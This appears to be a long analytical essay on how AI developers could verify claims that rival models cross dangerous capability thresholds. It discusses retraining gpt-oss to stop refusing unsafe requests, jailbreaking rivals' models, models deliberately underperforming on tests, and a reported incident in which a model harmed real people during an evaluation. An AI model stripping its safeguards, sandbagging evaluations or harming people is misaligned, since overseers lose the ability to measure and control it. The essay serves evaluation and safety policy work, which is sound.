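The number of attempts that should count depends on what a real attacker could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that a version of gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They note that someone searching published source code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but that hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would attract attention.

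The attacker must also be able to recognize a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised scores by 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it didn't. Someone attacking a computer soon finds out whether the attack worked, but a novice with ten different answers to a laboratory problem may not know which one is correct.

### Refusals and faulty connections

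A developer can test a version of its own model that almost never refuses, but it often tests a rival's closed model through an ordinary account, with all the rival's safeguards in place. A refusal then counts as a failure, even though the model may have been able to do the task.

The result can depend heavily on testing effort. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, on which experts score about 20%. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, including training to stop refusing, the model beat the experts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that the difference between versions with and without safeguards grew with model size in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If that holds more widely, refusals will hide more capability in the larger models that matter most, but two families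 are too few to be sure.

Testers can try jailbreaks on a rival's model, as OpenAI did in this study, but a failed jailbreak leaves them as uncertain as before. Government bodies can sometimes arrange to test without the outer filters, as UK AISI / CAISI did for the American models they compared with Kimi K3.

The service used to run a model can also lower its score. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies and found that scores varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One host never received the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Epoch counted such errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally doesn't do, so the differences are larger than a careful tester would report. The hosts had more trouble with newer models, so a developer that tests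 a rival's model in the week of its release is likely to underrate it.

A software defect in Starace's experiment affected some results more than others, causing many runs to fail when Claude models used the two more elaborate scaffolds. The gap between Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds is 28 points when Starace excludes the failed runs, but only 14 if they count as wrong answers.

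### Further training and the gpt-oss study

Training a model further is the most thorough way to find out what it can be made to do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous test of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its other abilities did not suffer.

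For biology, they then trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. The trained model improved substantially on many tests but remained below expert level at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, by one point on one of four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

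Training on 264 hacking challenges achieved much less. The model's improvement on professional-level challenges was small enough to be chance, and no other method tried added more than four points. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and many of its failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early. Expert effort therefore revealed almost no extra capability in hacking, though it had revealed a good deal in the other subject, and this difference would have been hard to predict.

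OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It gave none of them the same extra training or tools as gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge "underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". In tests run with SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3–5 points higher on average than DeepSeek's model, which had a web browser but no extra training. It is not known whether gpt-oss would still have led if DeepSeek's model had received the same training and tools.

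The study's fairest comparison is between the rivals and the released gpt-oss without a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss. But gpt-oss did significantly better than all the rivals on a new set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, which experts wrote from protocols that weren't online. Models that perform equally well may also differ after extra training.

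This unequal effort made OpenAI's conclusion more cautious. OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from models that anyone could already download. Because it tested its own model harder, it was more likely to overstate the added danger than to miss it. Wallace and colleagues likewise argue that a rival that does better despite less thorough testing is probably more capable.

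The study provides weaker evidence that gpt-oss itself was below the threshold, since that conclusion rests on the model's failures. The team used small training sets and basic scaffolds, and didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. It lists all of these as reasons it might have missed some ability.

Testers can also put in more effort than a real attacker could. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their training sets probably took more expertise than a novice has. If a developer spent a million dollars training a rival's open-weight model until it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that would show that well-funded experts can produce such a model, but not that novices already have one, unless someone publishes the retrained version. OpenAI's framework says its tests should approximate what the expected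 attacker could extract from a model, and the same limit makes sense when testing a rival's model.

### What unequal effort does to a comparison

| | Rival's model tested hard | Rival's model tested weakly |
|---|---|---|
| **Own model tested hard** | The fairest comparison | The rival looks weaker than it is, so a true parity claim may fail |
| **Own model tested weakly** | The developer's model looks no better than the rival's, so a false parity claim may succeed | Both scores are too low, and real differences may disappear |

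Most developers are in the top right cell, because they have full access to their own models and little to their rivals'. A mistake there is inconvenient for a developer with a true claim, but it leaves the developer's safeguards in place. The bottom left cell is more dangerous for the public. A developer could end up there without being dishonest. For example, it might compare a rival's open-weight model, stripped of its refusals, with the version of its own model that it sells to customers, which scores lower because it refuses more.

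The developer may already have much higher scores for its model from its own threshold tests. It should use those scores to judge how much the model would add to the danger.

OpenAI allows for abilities that tests of its own models may have missed. A developer that relies on a competitor clause can't make the same allowance for a rival's model by treating its scores as lower bounds, because doubt about the rival has to count against relaxing safeguards. The developer should credit the rival only with what testers have seen it do.

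### Why open weights allow stronger tests, and why the results date

Testers control almost everything that limits a test of an open-weight model. They can run the model on their own machines with the correct settings, remove its refusals, train it further and repeat a task a thousand times without the developer blocking their account. They can also use secret test questions without sending them to another company. Outsiders usually can't do most of this with a closed model. Even METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about training and elicitation when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a competitor can't expect that sort of help.

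So if the testers used these advantages, an open-weight model's failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than a closed model's failure would be. The result still applies only to the model and methods of that date. Users can train an open model further for particular tasks, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. Someone may publish a better scaffold six months after the test. Tokens also get cheaper, so a hobbyist may later be able to afford a run that only a company could afford at release.

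A successful attack by an open-weight model remains valid evidence for longer than a failed one, because nobody can withdraw the weights. GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks on Firefox, and better tools can only add to its known abilities. But if testers find that an open-weight model can't complete an attack, they should repeat the test when better methods appear, even though the developer hasn't changed the model.

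## Does a strong test result show that the threshold itself has been crossed?

Even careful tests measure only proxies for the harm that a capability threshold describes. The same model, such as Kimi K3, can look strong or weak depending on which proxy a tester picks.

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. In the launch announcement (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on all eight coding benchmarks in the accompanying table, and on two of them it beat every model listed. These results would help a developer looking for an open-weight rival to cite, but none of the table's 35 rows measured hacking.

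A week later, UK AISI / CAISI published hacking results for K3. The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from The Decoder.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
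| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

ExploitBench gives models known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 earned its 32% only from intermediate stages such as making the program crash, and never achieved *arbitrary code execution*, which means running code of the attacker's choice. Opus 4.8 had scored 38% in CAISI's earlier test, so it was probably better than K3 at this kind of attack, even though K3 beat it on every coding test in Moonshot's table. The six-point difference is weak evidence, though, because GLM-5.2's score moved by three points between the two assessments.

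### How much 0 out of 41 rules out

K3 did not take over V8 in any of the 41 tasks, but it may still be able to do so occasionally. If the tasks are a random sample of similar flaws, and K3 can take over V8 using a share p of such flaws, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^41. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 7%, so K3's success rate is below about 7% at 95% confidence. The strongest models succeeded on 49% of the tasks.

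Luck can't explain a gap of that size. But a rate of 7% would still be valuable to an attacker who needs only one way in. Someone with ten suitable flaws to try would have about an even chance of getting at least one working attack.

The 41 tasks all come from one heavily defended program, so they aren't a random sample, and K3 might do much better against neglected office software.

UK AISI and CAISI called their findings preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their hacking tests. K3 was tested with its safeguards on, unlike the American models, but it still attempted attacks, so refusals probably don't explain its low scores. UK AISI planned to run its own set of tests on K3 once the weights were public.

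The network simulation has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can succeed, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal.

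K3's success shows that it can attack networks, but not that it meets the part of OpenAI's High threshold that concerns reasonably well-defended targets, because the simulation left out the defenses.

Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and found a similar pattern. The model did well on short technical tasks and completed one of Irregular's long hacking scenarios. But in open-ended research on real targets, which is closer to what the thresholds describe, K3 made progress without any verified successes. Irregular thinks the best closed models are ahead mainly because they stay reliable over long operations, and less because they know more about security. If so, a benchmark made of short questions will tend to make a model like K3 look more capable than it is.

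### Can small models find what Mythos found?

A dispute earlier in 2026 shows how easily a partial result can become a claim that models are equally capable. Soon after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, AISLE, a security firm that uses AI to find software flaws, reported that small, cheap and open-weight models could recover much of Mythos's published analysis. If those models could do what Mythos did, Anthropic was withholding capabilities that people could already download.

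In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested models on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old mistake in the operating system FreeBSD, which copied network data into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. Fort gave eight models the faulty function on its own, explained where its input came from and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the mistake, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

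The other flaw, in OpenBSD, was much subtler. To find it, a model had to work out what happens when a number becomes so large that it wraps around to a negative value. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, recovered the full chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound.

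After publication, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original code every time, but three of them also called the repaired code vulnerable every time, so their success on the original is almost no evidence that they can recognize the flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b was right about both versions in every run.

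Critics also objected that Fort had shown the models where to look. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, reports testing five models, two of which it classes as open source. It gave each model the entire file containing the flaw and ran each test eight times. No model produced a completely correct finding for either flaw. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six.

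Semgrep used a simple prompt, however, and a better workflow can change the result. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a workflow in which the model divided a file into sections and separate agents examined each one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it all three times. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run, but had only partial success on two others. Neither model is open-weight, so these results support the claim that such abilities are publicly accessible, but not that downloadable models have them.

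### AISLE's reply, and what nobody tested

In *System Over Model*, Fort responded to Semgrep's objection, the main one, with a scanner that gives a cheap model every file in a codebase, one at a time, and then has it recheck its findings. Three open-weight models each examined the whole FreeBSD file three times. They found the flaw in six of the nine runs and raised one false alarm in nine runs on the repaired version. This largely answers the objection for the FreeBSD flaw, but Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw again this way.

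Fort also ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the automated checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 or 40 most promising, with help from coding assistants, and found several previously unknown bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All the experiments together cost less than $100. This is impressive, but the scanner used GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model, and had a good deal of help from people who know what a real vulnerability looks like.

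The blogger clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both runs missed the known flaw. When clearbluejar rescanned only the file containing the flaw, Gemma 4 31B found it 17 times out of 17, so its first miss was probably bad luck. False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run had produced 30 supposedly valid findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to 5.

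These experiments all tested whether models could find flaws, but a model that can find a flaw may be unable to turn it into a working attack. Mythos's ability to build such attacks was the most striking part of Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic reported that Mythos produced 181 working exploits in a test on Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic ran this test itself and had a decision to defend, but the difference is very large. Opus 4.6 had still found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in every one of Vidoc's runs, so matching Mythos's discoveries is poor evidence that a model can match its attacks.

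Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible outlines, but none proposed Mythos's method of delivering the attack in 15 separate pieces, and nobody tested whether the alternatives worked. Fort states that the experiments don't show open models finding and weaponizing the flaw from start to finish. People who cited the work as proof that anyone could already do what Mythos did claimed more than Fort did.

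AISLE later pointed to more than 200 publicly recorded vulnerabilities it had found with widely available or open-source-derived models. It also noted that only one of the five issues Mythos reported in curl, a widely used data transfer tool, was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. This is decent evidence that a good system built around ordinary models can rival Mythos at finding flaws. But such a system takes expertise to build and run, so it doesn't follow that an amateur with a downloaded model can do the same. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all concluded that the software around the model matters a great deal, and they may well be right, though all three sell tools for finding flaws.

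GLM-5.3's complete attacks made the stronger claim more plausible by September. But a developer that declared parity in April based on AISLE's first experiment would have had no evidence for it.

### From virology questions to laboratory work

In biology, the gap between a test and the harm is even wider, because a person has to do the laboratory work. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its High threshold. A developer that concluded from the score alone that o3 was High would have contradicted OpenAI, which set the threshold and knew the model best.

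Uplift studies measure something closer to the harm. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

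This is a large effect, and even the low end of the statistical margin (2.6 to 6.9 times) is more than trivial. But the study had only 57 participants, and everyone knew whether they had AI help. The models also often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them. So even before any laboratory work, the novices failed to draw on some of the ability that a benchmark measures, because they didn't ask the right questions or didn't recognize the best answers.

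The most direct public evidence comes from a randomized laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

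| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models gave no detectable advantage in completing the core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI did tend to get further, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

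The models may still have helped. So few people finished the core tasks that the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI raising it 2.6-fold. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results across all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

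The trial's comparison with ordinary internet resources resembles the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, so the trial is much better evidence about the threshold than o3's exam score. But OpenAI requires "meaningful" assistance, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a 1.4-fold improvement qualifies, even if the estimate were precise.

The trial also differs from what the threshold describes. For safety, participants made a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Many were biology students, and real attackers might have more time or be more determined. The models of late 2026 are also much stronger than those tested, so the trial can't show that they fall short of the threshold. But an excellent virology score doesn't prove that a new open-weight model is High. o3 also had an excellent score, and the trial, which used models of that generation, found no clear effect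 on the core laboratory work.

### Declarations made as a precaution

A rival's own announcement about a threshold may not show that its model has crossed it, because many such announcements are only precautions. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it said it hadn't determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

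According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found that Opus 4 notably helped novices with acquiring biological weapons, and this contributed to the decision. But Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants. Hong and colleagues began their trial a few weeks after Opus 4 came out, let participants use any of Anthropic's models, and found no clear benefit in completing the core tasks. Anthropic may still have been right to be cautious, since it had to decide before anyone had those results.

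Doubt about a rival's model has to count against relaxing safeguards, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a company loses 1 unit if it adds unnecessary safeguards, and society loses 9 if the company wrongly goes without them, though the second figure could be far higher. If p is the chance that the company's model has crossed the threshold, the expected loss is 1 − p with safeguards and 9p without them. The company should therefore add them once p exceeds 10%.

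Suppose a second company wants to drop its safeguards on the grounds that the first company's model is dangerous, and the rest of its case is sound. If p is the chance that the first company's model really has the capability, keeping the safeguards has an expected loss of p and dropping them has an expected loss of 9(1 − p). The second company should therefore drop them only if p exceeds 90%. If p is 30%, the first company should guard its model and the second should keep its safeguards. A precautionary declaration may establish only that p was high enough to justify guarding the first company's model.

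Treating every precaution as proof that a model has crossed the threshold could also discourage honesty. A company that was unsure about its model might hesitate to announce stricter protections if competitors could use the announcement as an excuse to weaken their own.

### What a positive finding looks like

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On August 18, it still described its evidence as preliminary. OpenAI announced a positive finding of Critical capabilities on September 1 and repeated it in its *Safety overview* (2026) two days later, when it released the model.

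A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench didn't establish that it can do either, because the benchmark supplies the flaws.

OpenAI's further tests came much closer to the threshold's wording. OpenAI reported that Astra, while working on the newer V8 flaws, discovered two that nobody had known about and used them in an attack. In the expert-led tests, its browser attack ran commands on the computer itself once the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The testers could see directly whether these attacks worked, so they didn't have to guess how an exam score would translate into practice.

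There is still some doubt about whether Astra crossed the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's public account describes attacks on one browser and one operating system. The threshold also requires the model to find and exploit such flaws without human help, but the account doesn't specify how much guidance the experts gave Astra. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for much of this. However, the company accepted delays to Astra because of the danger, so it is less likely to have exaggerated for publicity.

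Another developer could reasonably cite the September finding as evidence of what Astra can do, but should not have cited the August 7 announcement as such. But OpenAI notes that its published hacking results come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a program for defensive security work, not from the default version. To cite Astra under a competitor clause, a developer would still need evidence of what the people it worries about can do with the version available to them.

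## What can be known about rival models that outsiders cannot test freely?

Some rival models are easier to check than OpenAI's Astra, and others are much harder. The table ranks four ways of releasing or withholding a model, from most to least open, and shows which of the five parts of the claim an outsider can check under each.

| | Downloadable weights | Public service | Restricted release | Internal use only |
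|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Yes | Successes count, but failures may be refusals | Only through the developer or testers it approves | Only through the developer or testers it approves |
| **Access** | Yes | Yes | Partly, from the developer's account of who has it | Yes, and the claim usually fails here |
| **Safeguards** | Yes, by removing them | Refusals, but not monitoring | Very little | Very little |
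| **Comparison** | Yes | Roughly | Only if someone with access tests both models | Only if someone with access tests both models |
| **Duration** | Yes | No, because the developer can change the service | No | No |

Outsiders can check less about models further to the right in the table, but they often need to check less too. A claim about a model that never leaves the company fails because the people of concern can't use the model, however capable it is. A claim about a restricted release usually fails for the same reason, unless those people are among the approved users or someone steals the weights.

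This shortcut doesn't work for every threshold. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, and one worry there is that models will greatly speed up AI research. A company's own staff can do this with a model that nobody outside the company has used, so the rival models most relevant to this threshold may be the ones hardest for outsiders to learn about.

### Testing a public service

A competitor can open an account with a rival's service but must accept the rival's terms. By 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. The companies' rules also prohibited bypassing safety measures without permission. These rules don't clearly ban a competitor from measuring how good a model is, and developers regularly publish scores for each other's models.

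An AI company can decide how far rivals may test its models. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

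A serious test for a competitor clause would have to go beyond benchmarks. The tester would have to ask the rival's model for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, then try to defeat its refusals. The rival's rules forbid this, and its monitoring team would see the same thing as in a real attack. If the rival bans the account halfway through, the tester has learned something about the safeguards but can't finish measuring the capability.

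Rivals can agree to give each other better access than this. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and each relaxed some of its outer filters for the tests. The tests mainly covered behavior, such as resistance to jailbreaks, and didn't determine whether either model had crossed a capability threshold. But the same arrangement could in principle cover dangerous capabilities.

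Without an agreement, a competitor has to rely on the rival's own documents, and some rivals have published very little. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was xAI's first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind.

### What government testers and outside evaluators can see

Government institutes can learn more about rival models than competitors can. UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with their safeguards disabled, which gave them evidence of capability that few companies could match, though it doesn't show what an ordinary user could get from those models.

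The written findings also mostly report the American models' results as averages. Averages were enough to show where Kimi K3 stood, which is what the institutes wanted to know, but a developer relying on a competitor clause needs results for one particular model.

Governments can't simply give such access to every company that asks. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the British institute disclosed a serious incident in August. During a safety evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without safeguards and connected to the internet, carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organizations. Governments may also keep results to themselves, as CAISI did for months with its tests of DeepSeek's R1.

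Private evaluators sometimes learn things that no test could show them. METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 relied partly on an "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI answered. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

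In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

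The value of such a conclusion to a competitor depends on the terms of publication. Anthropic could veto the whole of a METR review published on October 20, or redact any part of it. That review was written before the new access began. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but if a developer can veto reviews, readers can't be sure that unfavorable ones get published.

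The terms had improved by November. For its next review, METR allowed Anthropic to redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings.

### A model that only its developer uses

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a rare public description of an unreleased model, an internal system called Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Model 2 is more capable than Mythos 5 and heavily used inside the company. 吕 adds that Anthropic had no plans to release it.

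Anthropic tested Model 2 on 449 real problems from its own research and engineering. Model 2 solved 62.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5. There may be a good explanation for the older model's higher score, but outsiders can't look for it because both the problems and Model 2 are private.

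The report also addressed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds, whether AI has doubled the overall speed of the company's research. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that an overall factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

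In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. So a competitor that relied on the public statement would have been more certain about whether the models had crossed the threshold than either Anthropic or METR was.

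METR's finding of "plausible" doesn't establish that the models had crossed the threshold either. Like a precautionary declaration, it is too weak a reason for a competitor to relax.

METR had found a larger problem with Anthropic's previous report, from February, which concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. The report drew on non-public evidence such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence, but accepted it because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

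Anthropic was right but hadn't shown it, which is a good argument for outside review. Competitors also take a risk when they accept a rival's summary of private evidence at face value, because the rival's next conclusion might be wrong and just as hard to check.

### Why safeguards are harder to verify

OpenAI's clause applies only if the rival has the capability and lacks comparable safeguards. One successful jailbreak shows that a model's refusals can fail, but refusals are only one layer of protection. A company may also monitor conversations, ban accounts, limit some abilities to verified users or report someone to the police. A tester who gets a dangerous answer doesn't know whether these other measures would later have stopped a real attacker.

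A brief test can make a rival's safeguards look much weaker than they are, which under a competitor clause is a more dangerous mistake than making them look stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that each dangerous request carries a 5% chance that the rival will notice and ban the account. A tester who makes five requests has about a 77% chance of never seeing a ban and might report that the service has no working protection. A novice who needs 40 answers has only about a 13% chance of getting them all from one account, though a determined novice could open a second.

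Outsiders can also overestimate a model's safeguards, and so can its developer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. According to the article, an internal setting accidentally switched off the filters that block dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors, from May 2025, the month Anthropic announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, until April 2026. The setting also switched off record-keeping, so Anthropic's normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse, though the missing records presumably limited what it could find.

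A competitor testing Claude through the public service during those months would have found the filters working and could not have discovered that another group of users didn't have them. If Anthropic couldn't see this in its own systems, a rival's assurance that its protections work on every account is weaker evidence than it seems.

Capability tests have some shared benchmarks, but there is no agreed scale for safeguards. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardized claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or disprove. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but her point applies at least as well to the word "comparable" in OpenAI's clause. A rival might refuse more requests than OpenAI but monitor its users less, and the clause gives no method for deciding which company is more protective.

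In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured arguments, supported by evidence, that safeguards are good enough. Such arguments would help if rivals adopted a common form and showed them to someone outside the company. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Another limitation is that its guidelines deal with training, whereas most of the safeguards at issue in a competitor clause protect a model in use.

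### Proving a result without revealing the model

The simplest way to compare two closed models is for both developers to let a trusted third party test them. The tester keeps its questions secret, gives both models the same budget and effort, and tells each company only whether the models reached the threshold. This would also avoid direct exchanges between competitors, which antitrust law may limit. The government institutes already do much of this, as does METR for some developers. Everyone still has to trust the tester, and each developer has to hand over its model or provide special access.

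Secure hardware could reduce the amount of trust required. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an *enclave*, that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also *attest*, meaning that it issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used this in *Attestable Audits* (2025), and built a prototype that tests one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The idea works roughly as follows:

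1. The developer and the tester agree on a testing program, and an enclave loads it.
2. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, so both sides can check that it is the one they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with its questions. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score, together with a digital fingerprint of the weights.
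5. A user can later check whether a service running in an enclave has a model with the same fingerprint.

Enclaves add little to the cost of running a model. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that secure mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Designing the tests, inspecting the program and persuading the developer to take part are still necessary, and probably cost far more than the computing.

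A signed score proves only that certain weights achieved it under certain conditions, not that the public uses those weights. Step 5 can prove that too, but only if the developer serves all its customers from enclaves. Otherwise, a company could submit a specially trained model to the test and sell a different one.

The signature also doesn't prove that the test brought out the model's full ability. The agreed program fixes the prompts, scaffold and token budget, and the model may refuse or underperform on purpose. A signed success is still good evidence of ability, but a signed failure or a signed tie between two models may reflect only a weak test.

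The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted the signing keys from Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the developer has if the test runs in its own data center. Running the enclave on a neutral party's machines would make cheating harder, but it would require trusting that party to some extent, and the enclave was meant to replace such trust.

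*Cryptographic proofs* avoid relying on hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It can then produce a *zero-knowledge proof* that those weights gave a particular answer, which others can check without learning anything else about the weights. These proofs require much more computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, and a long hacking test involves a huge number of inferences. Faster methods may make proofs practical for short tests, but the same questions about deployment and elicitation would remain.

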